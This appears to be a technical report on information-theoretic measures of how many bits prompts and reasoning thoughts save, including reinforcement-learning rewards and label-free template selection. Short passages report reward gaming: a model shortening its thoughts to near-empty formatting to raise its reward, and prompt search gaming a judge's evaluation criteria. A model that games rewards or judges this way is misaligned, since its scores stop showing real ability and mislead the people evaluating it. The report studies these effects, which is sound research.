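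They tested matched deletion on networks that handle shapes and images. One network predicts whether a given location lies inside an object from a set of observed surface points. They built pairs of chairs that differed in one small feature of the seat. Deleting the 300 points on that feature reduced the saving by 17.66 bits per location, while deleting 300 points from an unchanged part of the chair, as a control, reduced it by 0.001 bits. The control deletion had a larger effect in a network that estimates depth from several photographs. Deleting a photograph that showed the relevant surface reduced the saving by 1.62 bits, and deleting one that did not show it reduced the saving by 0.55 bits. Without the control, all 1.62 bits would have seemed to come from what the photograph showed.

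These scores measure how far the model's prediction moves when a passage is deleted, because Chlon and Huang treat the prediction from the full context as the truth. A passage that makes a model confident of something false would also score highly. Deletion also undervalues repeated information. If a prompt contains the same hint twice, deleting one copy may not change the prediction.

Irrelevant material can also increase the number of bits needed. Given only 300 points from the rest of the chair, the shape network needed 4.99 bits per location to encode the feature. Adding eight more patches of points that missed the feature raised this to 9.06 bits. The extra points can't have reduced the available information, so the network must have used or stored it less well.

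For language models, Chlon and Huang applied the method to fact-checking. They used VitaminC, a dataset that pairs claims with passages that support them, refute them or leave the matter open. A model gives the probability that a claim is true, once with the passage and once without it. If the passage raises the probability from q to p, it supplies this many bits:

bits supplied = p log2(p/q) + (1 − p) log2[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

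Setting p to 0.95 in the same expression gives the number of bits the claim needs to reach that probability. A claim that starts at 0.3 needs 1.39 bits. A passage that raises it to 0.97 supplies 1.51 bits, which is enough, while one that raises it to 0.6 supplies only 0.28.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-mini to score 800 examples by their shortfall, which is the bits needed minus the bits supplied. For both models, the score separated supporting passages from insufficient ones with an AUROC of 0.91, meaning the supporting passage had the smaller shortfall in 91% of random pairs of one supporting and one insufficient passage. Chance would give 50%. Among 390 groups that held the claim fixed and changed the passage, the supporting passage did better in 370 with one model and 371 with the other. With a cutoff of 0.95, the method flagged 95% and 93% of insufficient passages as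 inadequate, but it also flagged about a quarter of the supporting ones. Some of these may be claims that the model already gave a probability of 0.95 without the passage, because the method passes a claim only if the passage raises its probability from below the cutoff to above it.

Comparing different passages for the same claim controls well for format and shows that changes in probability follow the content of the evidence. But the AUROC doesn't show that the deletion was necessary, because the probability with the passage present might separate many of these cases by itself. The experiment also tests only one yes-or-no judgement per claim, so it doesn't show how well matched deletion would work for long answers such as proofs.

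### The model as a computer

Chlon and Huang's split depends on a true distribution that is usually unknown. Pass bases the score on the model alone. He starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print a given text. The number of bits a prompt takes off this program would be a natural measure of the prompt's value, but no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

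We can still put an upper bound on a text's Kolmogorov complexity. The standard bound, given by Hu, is the text's code length under a model plus the length of a description of the model, give or take a small term. For a language model with billions of parameters, that description is so long that the bound is almost uninformative for a single sentence.

Pass avoids this problem by using the language model as the computer. When a model samples a reply, its choices depend on random numbers, which we can combine into a single number between 0 and 1. As in arithmetic coding, each possible output has its own interval between 0 and 1, whose width is the output's probability. A program is a string of bits that gives the first binary digits of the random number. It forces an output if every number starting with those digits lies in the output's interval.

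Suppose an output has probability 0.3 and occupies the interval from 0.35 to 0.65. Its code length is 1.74 bits. One binary digit can pick out only 0 to 0.5 or 0.5 to 1, and neither fits inside the interval. Two digits pick out a quarter of the line, and no quarter fits either. With three digits, the piece from 0.375 to 0.5 fits, so the shortest program has 3 bits. A program's piece can't be wider than the interval that contains it, so the program is never shorter than the code length. Rounding the width down to a power of two adds less than 1 bit, and lining the piece up with the grid adds at most 1 more, so the gap is always less than 2 bits.

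We can treat bits saved as a reduction in description length because measuring a prompt's value by program lengths or by probabilities gives results that differ by less than 2 bits. The probability version is easier to use because it works with approximate inputs. If each of the model's log probabilities is off by at most 0.001 bits, the score for a 1,000-token target is off by at most about 2 bits.

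### Padding and long targets

Pass also shows how a worthless prompt can get a large score. The target is a string of random tokens, and the prompt contains the same string in a way that makes the model copy it. With a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, 100 random tokens normally take about 1,660 bits, and the prompt saves nearly all of them. The same trick works when the target includes something valuable. If the model can prove a theorem unaided, someone can add a random string to the end of the proof as a harmless comment and put that string in the prompt. The prompt then gets a large score for the proof plus comment, although it contributed nothing to the mathematics.

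Pass says that the measure is working as intended here, since it measures how many bits it takes to describe whatever target the researcher declares. His main remedy is to choose the target more carefully. A numerical answer can be written in one standard form, and if a program can check proofs, the target can be the program's verdict, "accept", instead of the proof's exact wording. For texts without a standard form or a checker, he suggests having another model reword the target while keeping its meaning, in the hope that this removes the padding. He leaves testing this idea to future work. When the padding comes last and is easy to identify, a simpler precaution is to add up the savings on the proof's tokens separately.

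A prompt found by automatic search may supply the answer itself instead of drawing on what the model knows. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) froze a trained model's weights and optimised only a few "soft" prompt vectors, lists of numbers that take the place of prompt tokens, to make the model output a chosen text. This worked for passages from books and for random token sequences up to a critical length, after which success dropped sharply. The model can't have known the random sequences, so the information must have come from the vectors. A search that makes a true fact more probable might also be putting that fact into the prompt. One way to check is to run the same search on an untrained network, which has learned no facts.

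### Counting the prompt as well

The number of bits a prompt saves doesn't include the length of the prompt itself. *Prompting Complexity* (Cosma, 2026) proposes measuring only that length, using the shortest plausible prompt that makes a model produce a given text when it always picks the most probable token. In the paper's example, Alice has a model expand a few rough notes into a polished email, and Bob uses the same model to write his reply the same way. Relative to the model they share, each long email contains little more information than the notes behind it. The prompts must be readable text, which keeps the measure close to what people would write.

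Cosma's measure separates text the model has learned from text supplied in the prompt, even when the prompts for both save many bits. Suppose a model has been trained to recite a long passage whenever it sees a certain trigger token. The trigger may save hundreds of bits, and so may a prompt that contains a random string to copy. By Cosma's measure, the passage needs only one token (if the trigger counts as plausible text), while a typical random string needs a prompt roughly as long as itself.

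*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) combines the two ideas by using a language model's probabilities to measure the prompt in bits. Under its definition, a continuation that the model would produce anyway, such as "11, 13" after "1, 3, 5, 7, 9", adds no bits. This suggests a rough check on any large saving. If a trigger token takes 17 bits to specify and saves 300, the choice of trigger can account for only about 17 of the bits saved, and the other 283 or so depend on what the model already contains. Those 283 bits may still be prior repair, since a short note that the text is in Finnish could save that much on a long Finnish document.

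Shortest-prompt measures are very hard to compute. The only known exact method for Cosma's measure is to try every prompt, which takes exponential time. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that merely deciding whether a reasonably short prompt can reach a given loss is NP-complete, even for a task with a single input and output. Any prompt that works gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest, but a failed search doesn't show that no short prompt exists. Cosma also defines looser versions that accept an approximate copy of the text, or any output that meets a specification. Each measurement applies to only one model. Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a constant from one general-purpose computer to another, but a text that one language model produces from a short prompt may be impossible to get from another with any prompt.

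### Giving credit to the author

Another proposal divides the saving by the target's original code length. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use this ratio to estimate how much of a text's information comes from the person who wrote the prompt:

human contribution = bits saved / code length without the prompt

The ratio makes long and short texts comparable, but it also fails to separate what the prompt supplied from what the model already knew. In the test with four letters, the format prompt saved 4 bits out of 6, so its author would get 67% of the credit for the answer, even though the prompt contained no information about it. Someone who types a trigger token could get nearly all the credit for a passage the model had memorised. These figures are reasonable measures of the prompt's influence over the output, since the text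 would have been very unlikely without the prompt, but they are poor measures of authorship.

Earlier work on "usable information" by Xu and colleagues (2020) and Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) solves the format problem better. Chlon and Huang describe their score as the pointwise form of this quantity for a single frozen model. The original version uses a family of predictors. It is the shortest code length that any of them achieves without the input, minus the shortest that any achieves with it. A good predictor without the input would have learned that the answers are the letters A to D in equal shares and would need only 2 bits for each, so a prompt that showed only the format would save no bits.

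With a frozen model, researchers can get close to this by including the format in the baseline and measuring only what the rest of the prompt adds. This removes most of the prior repair, at least when the model was wrong only about the format. The remaining saving is information minus decoding loss, and researchers still can't tell from it where the information came from.

Suppose a puzzle's answer is one of four equally likely planets, and the baseline already gives each planet a probability of 1/4. One prompt names the correct planet, and another describes it, for example as the planet with the Great Red Spot. A model that has learned basic astronomy gives the correct planet a probability close to 1 in both cases. Each prompt saves about 2 bits, and the formula counts both savings as information, with no prior repair and no decoding loss. But the first prompt supplied the answer, while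 the second worked only because the model could connect the Great Red Spot with Jupiter. In a model without that knowledge, the name would still save 2 bits, but the description would save none. We can see this difference only by comparing models, because one prompt's saving in one model is the same whether the prompt or the model supplied the answer.

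## Models that reason before they answer

In the examples so far, the model answered immediately. Many current models first write text for their own use, called thinking tokens, then a special marker that ends the thinking, and then the answer. The answer's probability depends on which thinking tokens the model happened to write, so a prompt score has to take them into account.

### Why the simple score fails

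For a thinking model, we have to average the answer's probability over everything the model might think first:

P(answer) = average over thoughts of P(answer | thought)

Nobody can list all the possible thoughts, so researchers sample some. Each sampled thought gives an exact probability for the answer, but the average may depend on thoughts too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose 99 thoughts in 100 give the correct answer a probability of 1/1024, and one in 100 gives it a probability of 1/2. The true average is about 0.006, which is 7.4 bits. Someone who samples 20 thoughts has an 82% chance of missing the rare, helpful ones and reporting 10 bits.

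Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, point out that a small sample of thoughts makes the code length look longer, on average, than it is. For one model they trained on maths problems, the measured code length fell from 2.84 to 1.90 bits per token when they used 32 thoughts instead of one.

Even a perfect average would miss one of the main ways a hint can help, which is by reducing how much reasoning the model needs. Suppose a model reliably solves a problem after 2,000 thinking tokens, and a hint lets it finish in 200. The answer's probability is close to 1 either way, so the hint saves almost no bits. Forcing the model to answer without thinking doesn't solve this, because the hint may help only if the model can reason with it first.

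### Charging for computation

Pass deals with both problems by treating thinking as a cost. He starts with a single sampled thought and considers stopping it after each of its tokens. At each stopping point, he adds the end-of-thinking marker, computes the answer's code length, and adds the base-2 logarithm of the computation used. The smallest total is the score for that thought:

cost of a thought = minimum over t of [ −log2 P(answer | first t tokens of the thought) + log2(computation used) ]

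Leonid Levin combined program length and running time in this way in 1973. The logarithm puts them on the same scale, so halving the answer's probability or doubling the computation adds one bit.

Pass then samples many thoughts with and without the prompt, and compares the medians:

value of prompt = median cost without the prompt − median cost with it

The table shows an invented problem. For simplicity, all thoughts are alike, and computation is the number of thinking tokens plus four tokens for the marker and the answer. Each entry is the answer's code length plus the logarithm of the computation.

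| Thinking tokens | Without hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 11 + 2 = 13 |
| 60 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| 252 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| 1,020 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

If the model has to answer at once, the hint halves the probability of the correct answer, so the simple score is −1 bit. But the lowest totals are 9 bits without the hint and 7 bits with it, so the hint is worth 2 bits under Pass's measure.

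These bits also give a ratio of token counts. Suppose we keep a thought fixed and sample answers after it until the correct one appears. If the correct answer has probability g, this takes 1/g attempts on average, and if each attempt uses k tokens, the expected number of tokens is k/g. The total in the table is the base-2 logarithm of k/g. The hint therefore reduces the number of tokens needed from 2^9, or 512, to 2^7, or 128. In general, a prompt worth b bits divides the median number of tokens needed by 2^b.

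This is the number of bits needed to reproduce a known answer, which may be quite different from the number needed to find it. The calculation uses the correct answer to choose the best stopping point, but someone still working on the problem couldn't know to stop at token 60.

If the target is a checker's verdict, each thought is measured by the logarithm of the computation used by the time its work first passes the check, or infinity if it never passes. On hard problems, this can leave a hint's value undefined. For example, if a hint raises the share of successful thoughts from 1% to 40%, the median is infinite both with and without the hint. Pass allows other quantiles, so a researcher could instead compare the 1% of thoughts that pass with the least computation, but this takes many more samples.

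### Typical thoughts and lucky ones

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, take a different approach to tasks with a checker. Let F(t) be the probability that the model finds an accepted answer within t steps. A search that restarts after every t steps needs 1/F(t) attempts on average, so its expected cost is t/F(t). The best choice of t gives:

search cost = minimum over t of t / F(t)

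The ordinary average running time is unsuitable here because a tiny chance of running forever makes it infinite, even if a search that gives up and restarts would finish quickly. The searcher doesn't have to know the best time limit t in advance, since standard restart schedules come within a logarithmic factor of the minimum search time.

Achille and Soatto treat learning as a way to save time, which helps with the earlier problem of crediting a model with work done by a search. They prove that, for an ideal solver, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from training equals the number of bits that the training data and the solution share.

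Pass does not value a prompt by comparing the logarithms of the search cost with and without it, because the result can depend on very rare thoughts. Suppose one thought in 20 solves a problem after 100,000 tokens, which gives a search cost of 2 million. If one in 10,000 also finds a trick that solves it after 50 tokens, the true search cost is only 500,000. A sample of 64 thoughts would miss the trick more than 99% of the time and overestimate the cost by a factor of four. If the trick were the only way to solve the problem, the sample would probably give no estimate.

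The two measures are closely related. Pass shows that if we add log2(1/δ) bits for relying on the fraction δ of thoughts that need the fewest bits, and then choose the best δ, we get the logarithm of the search cost. The median is easier to estimate and describes what to expect from running the model once, but it's less suitable for finding out what the model can do. A model that proves a theorem in one thought out of 10,000 is capable of proving it, because anyone with a proof checker and enough computing power can get the proof. The rarity of that thought adds about 13 bits to the logarithm of the search cost, but the thought doesn't affect the median.

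### A test on twelve word problems

Pass tried his measure on 12 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with worked solutions, using a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Each solution had at least three steps, and the prompt was the first step. In one problem, 300 birds visit a lake on the first day, the number doubles on the second day and falls by 200 on the third, and the answer is the three-day total of 1,300. The prompt for this problem was the calculation that there were 600 birds on the second day.

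Pass put this step at the start of the model's thinking because, in a preliminary comparison, it had much less effect in the user's message. For each problem, he sampled 64 thoughts with the step and 64 without it, and he weighted each token the model writes 32 times as heavily as each token it reads.

Six of the 12 prompts had positive value at all three cost percentiles he highlighted (the 20th, 50th and 80th). In five of these six, the correct step made the right answer less probable if the model had to answer at once, so the simple score would have rated these useful prompts as harmful. In the sixth, the step helped only slightly. One possible reason for the drop is that a number in the first step, such as 600, competes with the final answer until the model has done the rest of the sum.

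The other six prompts either hurt or had mixed effects, and some helped at one quantile but hurt at another. A correct step from a human solution may be redundant for the model or lead it to a worse approach.

Pass also recalculated the values with thinking tokens counted at the lower rate used for reading. Several of the clearly useful prompts then had a value close to zero, which suggests that they had mainly reduced how much the model wrote. Others kept a substantial advantage, so they probably led the model to thoughts that made the right answer more likely.

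The experiment, which Pass presents as an illustration, shows that the two scores can disagree, but it's much too small to show how often. The medians, unlike the probabilities for an immediate answer, are estimated from samples. With 64 thoughts per condition, his general guarantee is only that the sample medians lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the true distributions, with about 98% confidence. The count of six is also hard to interpret, because a prompt with no real effect would still be positive at all three quantiles about one time in eight if the three signs were independent, and one time in two if they always agreed. The experiment also had no matched control, such as a first step from an unrelated problem.

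*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) uses the contrast between immediate and later help to train a model that rewrites questions so that another model solves them more often. A judge model measures how predictable the correct answer is directly from the question, before and after the rewrite. The rewriter loses reward if its rewrite makes the answer much easier to predict, which penalises rewrites that give the answer away. A rewrite that clarifies the problem should mostly escape the penalty if it helps only after some thinking.

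### Rewarding thoughts for the bits they save

A thought comes before the answer just as a prompt does, so we can score it in the same way. Some researchers use this score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its better-scoring outputs more likely. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) had a model write several short thoughts at the same point in ordinary text, and rewarded those that made the true next tokens more probable than the others did. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) instead had the model think and then name the next token, and rewarded it only if the token was right.

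Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, short for reinforcement learning pre-training, used the saving itself:

reward = log P(next token | text so far, thought) − log P0(next token | text so far)

P0 is the probability that a copy of the model gives the next token without thinking first. After each training step, the copy's weights move only 0.1% of the way towards the current model's. The reward is the number of bits the thought saves in predicting the next token, converted to nats. Renard and colleagues classify this method as a cross-entropy game. It needs no answer key or checker, because the next token in any document serves as the answer.

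The copy is supposed to make the reward harder to exploit, but it has no effect on the paper's training update. The method samples several thoughts at one position, usually 16, and subtracts their average reward from each thought's reward. Every reward contains the same P0 term, so the subtraction cancels it. Training therefore depends only on how the thoughts compare with each other, as in *Quiet-STaR*. A thought that makes the next token less probable than it would be with no thought can still be reinforced if the other thoughts are even worse.

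RLP improved test scores. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens of text, rewarding thoughts at one position per document. Its average on maths and science benchmarks rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary training on the same text. In a separate test, they gave ordinary training 35 times as much text to match the computation RLP used for thinking. On a slightly different set of benchmarks, the model with ordinary training scored 38.0% and the RLP model scored 43.4%.

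RLP's lead over ordinary training shrank with later training, although the paper says these gains "compound". After identical post-training, the small model's lead fell from 5.2 percentage points to 2.6, and the lead of a model with 12 billion parameters fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. Before RLP, the larger model scored 25% on GPQA, a four-option science test, which is about what guessing would give. Post-training without RLP raised that score to 41%. Ordinary post-training therefore also provides much of RLP's early gain, perhaps including the habit of working through a question and answering in the expected form.

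Later methods differ in what the model has to predict. *GeneralThinker* (2026) keeps the model's thought, replaces its answer with the correct one, and uses that answer's log probability as the reward. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes another method that scores each part of a thought by how much it helps predict a later part of a reference solution. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2026) has the model predict the next segment of text and rewards correct predictions. It reports improvements of 4.6% in continued pre-training and 3.4% after post-training for Qwen3-8B-Base.

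### Earning the reward without better reasoning

A model writes its thought before it sees the target, so the thought can contain the answer only if the model worked it out or guessed it. The thought adds no information about what comes next beyond what the preceding text already provides. In Chlon and Huang's formula, any bits it saves on average therefore come from a smaller decoding loss, because the model makes better use of information it already had. Savings from thoughts are better evidence about the model than savings from a hint written by someone who knows the answer.

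But a model can make better use of information without reasoning. A thought could reduce the number of bits needed to predict a text by noting that it is a legal contract, or by making the model less overconfident. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) objects that predicting the next token is only a proxy for reasoning, and rewards the model for succeeding at tasks instead.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues provide the best evidence on this question. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models and rewarded thoughts by the log probability of a reference answer. On maths problems with short answers, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. The Qwen model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 21% to 57%, and its thoughts averaged about 380 tokens by the end of training. Fine-tuning the same model without thoughts gave only 18%, so the thoughts helped.

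On long proofs, Qwen earned a higher reward by shortening its thoughts from 226 tokens to 5.3, about 5 of which were formatting. The code length of the reference proofs fell by 0.24 bits per token, almost exactly as much as with fine-tuning that used no thoughts.

This was possible because the training method makes useful thoughts more likely and also trains the model directly to predict the reference answer after whatever thought it wrote. The direct training was enough to produce the whole gain. RLP changes the model only through its thought tokens, so its gains can't come from direct training on the answer.

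Thoughts may still help with long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the thoughts long by penalising short ones, but this hurt performance. They note that Tang and colleagues, using a similar reward and about ten times as much training, eventually did better than fine-tuning without thoughts. They also suggest that a long answer may give the model time to reason in its internal layers while it writes.

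Even when a model starts reasoning better, it may already have had the ability. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Given the same preceding text from a trained model's response to a maths problem, the two versions make similar predictions, except at the first two tokens of the response. When the researchers made the base model start with the opening the trained version preferred, it recovered most of the gain in accuracy. A standard opening contains no information about the particular problem, so the base model must already have been able to do most of the reasoning that followed.

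*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) finds something similar in a model that can either think first or answer directly. Reinforcement learning in the direct mode made the model behave more as it did in thinking mode. When the researchers exaggerated the change to its weights, it began writing the marker that ends a thought, at the point where it would normally do so in thinking mode. The original model never did this in 1,260 direct responses. Accuracy also rose, but never above the original model's accuracy in thinking mode.

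## Choosing among written prompts without an answer key

The prompt scores described so far need a target text, usually the correct answer. For many tasks, nobody has written down the correct answers, but a researcher still has to choose a template, the fixed wording placed around each input. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing the template based only on how the model's answers vary from one input to another.

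### Scoring a template by its answers

The method scores each template by the mutual information between the inputs and the model's answers, and keeps the template with the highest score. The calculation uses entropy, the average code length of an outcome when outcomes follow the stated probabilities. Entropy is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one answer is certain.

mutual information = entropy of the average answer distribution − average entropy of the individual answer distributions

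Suppose there are two film reviews, one positive and one negative, and three templates for asking a model which is which. The middle columns give the probability of the answer "positive", and the last three columns are in bits.

| Template | Positive review | Negative review | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
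| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

With template B, the model gives high probability to the same answer for both reviews. With template C, it gives the possible answers roughly equal probability for both reviews. Only template A makes the answer depend on the review.

Sorensen and colleagues read the model's probabilities for the answer's first token. They add together the probabilities of variants such as "yes" and "Yes", ignore tokens that don't begin a possible answer, and rescale the rest to sum to 1. When a task has a fixed list of answers, a template therefore can't improve its score by raising the list's total probability. This removes much of the prior repair that can inflate a count of bits saved.

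### The results in 2022

The researchers tested eight models, from a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on eight datasets. They wrote 20 templates for each dataset and used 500 inputs. With the largest model, the chosen template was more accurate than the average template on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 on three. On average, the method closed 90% of the gap between the average template and the best one.

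Smaller models gave less reliable results on four of the datasets. On two of these, COPA and WiC, hardly any template beat chance, so the choice of template made little difference. When those two are excluded, the method chose a better-than-average template 83% of the time across all the models.

The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.68 on ROCStories, where the model fills in a word missing from a short story. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, it was 0.92, calculated from the figures for every template in the paper's appendix. The SQuAD template with the highest score ranked only sixth in accuracy. It got 75.4% of the questions right, compared with 64.6% for the average template and 82.0% for the best, which closed 62% of the gap between those two. The eight most accurate templates also had the eight highest scores, but within that group the correlation was only about 0.2.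 The method seems better at ruling out bad templates than at ranking good ones, and the researchers suggest combining the answers from the top five.

With only a few examples, choosing templates by mutual information gave better ones on average than choosing by accuracy on the same examples with labels. Choosing by accuracy was often better when more examples were available.

### A common test of the selection rules

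Other researchers proposed similar rules but tested them on different datasets and prompts. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared these rules on 13 datasets with 100 templates each. The paper covers ten models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters but reports mainly on OPT 2.7B because the trends were similar across models.

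| Rule | What it prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Varied answers across the dataset, each given confidently | Best where some labels were more common than others |
| Global entropy | An even spread of top answers across the dataset | Best overall; strong where labels were balanced |
| Minimum description length | For each input, the template with the most confident answer | Close to global entropy where labels were balanced |
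| Zero-label selection | Agreement with the combined answers of all the templates | Among the best where the options changed with each question |
| Local entropy | Unconfident answers | Worse than the average template |
| Prompt perplexity | Prompts whose own text the model finds predictable | Worse than the average template |

No rule was best in every case. Yang and colleagues measured success as a share of the best template's F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Global entropy reached 87.8%, and a new rule that adds global entropy to the confidence of the answer on each input reached 95.0%. These percentages are not comparable with the 90% that Sorensen and colleagues report, which is a share of the gap between the average template's score and the best template's score. As a share of the best template's score, the template chosen for SQuAD would reach 92% and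 an average template 79%.

The comparison probably makes all the rules look somewhat better than they are, because Yang and colleagues left out datasets with very uneven labels and datasets on which every template did worse than random guessing. Label-free rules are most likely to fail on such datasets.

Choosing the prompt with the lowest perplexity did badly in other tests too. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average code length per token, measured here on the prompt instead of the answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rule may have done poorly in their test because their prompt formats varied, while the rule's inventors always put the input first. But *InstructEval* (Ajith, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 models on nine tasks and found that the instructions with the lowest perplexity were seldom better than average. When the prompt contained no solved examples, human-written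 instructions from a public collection did best on six of the nine tasks. *The language of prompting* (2023) also questions the assumption that models, including those trained to follow instructions, respond best to low-perplexity prompts.

### What calibration changed

Yang and colleagues also tried correcting the model's probabilities for bias towards particular answers, which they call calibration. They divide each answer's probability by its average probability over all the inputs. Suppose a template gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for a positive review and 0.7 for a negative one, so the model calls both positive. The average probabilities are 0.8 for "positive" and 0.2 for "negative". For the negative review, the corrected scores are 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for "positive" and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for "negative", so the model now labels it correctly, as it still does the positive review.

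The correction adds no information about either review. The model already distinguished them, but its bias toward "positive" hid this. This template's mutual information is only 0.05 bits, so a low score doesn't show that a model can't do the task.

Correcting the answers improved the results of every selection rule, but correcting only the probabilities used to choose the template made the results worse. With both corrections, a version of mutual information that uses all the tokens in each answer reached 96.9% of the best corrected template's F1. Two older corrections, which estimate the bias from blank or meaningless inputs such as "N/A", reduced performance however they were applied. The new correction pushes the answers towards an even split, so if nearly all the reviews really were positive, it could turn correct answers into wrong ones.

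### Newer models

Choosing a single template may matter less for recent models than it did for GPT-3. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and tested them with many wordings of each task. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the interaction between template and example, so a wording that helped with one example could hurt with another. No template chosen for a whole dataset can remove this variation. Choosing a template for each input might, but Yang and colleagues found that rules for doing so gave less stable results when the set of candidate templates changed.

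Sadrieh also found that the gap between the best and worst templates shrank when the models only had to rank a given list of answers, which is close to how Sorensen and colleagues got answers from their models. When the models wrote their answers freely, the gap was still between 34% and 57% of the average score. First-token probabilities can also be misleading. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) cites 2024 work by Wang, Ma and colleagues that found these probabilities don't match the answers instruction-tuned models write.

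The underlying idea has also held up in comparisons between tasks, rather than between templates for the same task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) covers 316 tasks built from 31 tabular datasets, and reports that the distribution of a model's predictions on unlabelled data is a strong signal of how well the model will do.

Several recent methods have a language model judge the outputs instead of measuring probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. In *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (2025), one model repeatedly writes new prompts and another compares the outputs in pairs to decide which prompt is better. *UPA* (2026) adds a tree search over possible prompts. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) makes a limited number of comparisons, choosing the most informative pairs, and found better prompts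 than other label-free methods on two benchmarks.

A judge may be able to recognise the right answer, which an entropy formula cannot do. But a judge will miss errors that it would make itself, and a search for prompts can exploit its criteria. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) found that their judge-based method did nearly as well without labels as with them on six of nine tasks. It produced prompts that gamed the evaluation criteria at a rate of 37%, against 86% for an earlier method called TextGrad. People also find the task hard. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), 20 people revised prompts for labelling data without an answer key, and only nine improved the accuracy of the labels.

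### Confidence as a substitute for labels

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Flatness-Aware Prompt Selection Improves Accuracy and Sample Efficiency*, explain why mutual information can work without labels. The entropy of an answer distribution is the code length the correct label would have, on average, if the model's probabilities were accurate. Mutual information can therefore stand in for the code length of the true labels, with an error that depends on how far the predictions differ from those labels:

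mutual information = entropy of the average answer distribution − average code length of the true labels + confidence error

The confidence error is the average code length of the true labels minus the average entropy of the answers. Shen and colleagues write it as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Their version is infinite whenever the model assigns any probability to a wrong label, so this report uses the difference instead.

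In a perfectly calibrated model, answers given with 60% probability are right 60% of the time, and the confidence error is zero. The average answer distribution also matches the true share of each label, so its entropy is the same for every template. The template with the highest mutual information then gives the true labels the shortest code length. Sorensen and colleagues expected GPT-3 to be fairly well calibrated because it was trained for only about 1.6 passes over its data on average, and networks trained for about one pass tend to be calibrated.

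Real models can depart from this ideal in both respects. Shen and colleagues treat the entropy of the average answer as a constant, but in the three-template example it was 0.47 bits for B and 1 bit for A and C. These differences seem useful, since global entropy, which uses only a version of this term, was the best existing rule in Yang and colleagues' comparison. The confidence error can also vary between templates. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) similarly splits a prompt's log-likelihood into mutual information and a penalty for mismatch with what the model learned in training, and argues that people who write prompts by intuition tend to ignore the penalty.

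Shen and colleagues add another signal, flatness, which measures how little a model's predictions change when its weights change slightly at random. In tests with GPT-2 models on six classification datasets, combining flatness with mutual information improved accuracy by 6% over mutual information alone. The combination still needs eight labelled examples per class to set the balance between the two signals.

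### Swapped labels

Suppose half the reviews in a dataset are positive and half are negative, and a model labels every review wrongly with full confidence. Averaged over the dataset, its predictions are evenly split and have an entropy of 1 bit, while each individual prediction has an entropy of 0. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit, the highest possible score, but accuracy is 0%. A model that labels every review correctly with full confidence also scores 1 bit.

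The score is almost as high in the earlier yes-or-no example, where the model gives each wrong answer a probability of 0.99. The correct answers take 6.64 bits each, but the model's own probabilities imply only 0.08 bits. The confidence error is the difference, 6.56 bits, which nobody can calculate without the labels. With four equally common labels, the model's answers can match the true labels one to one in 24 ways. All 24 score 2 bits, but nine give 0% accuracy.

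The model with swapped labels still has useful information, because it can tell positive reviews from negative ones. A single labelled example would reveal the swap, and reversing every answer would then give 100% accuracy. A model that answers "positive" to long reviews and "negative" to short ones is more troublesome. If half the reviews are long and length is unrelated to sentiment, this model also scores 1 bit, but its accuracy is 50% and reversing the answers doesn't help.

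A high score shows that a model's answers depend consistently on the input, but not which feature of the input they depend on or whether they are true. The model's confidence can't settle this either. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that if a transformer of the kind they study predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts wrongly but gives very low perplexity.

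The same problem affects methods that use a model's own labels as examples. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) studies a method that puts the model's answers back into the prompt as solved examples, asks again, and repeats this several times. This could make the answers more consistent even if they were wrong. The study compares the results with those from random labels and from true labels, which require an answer key.

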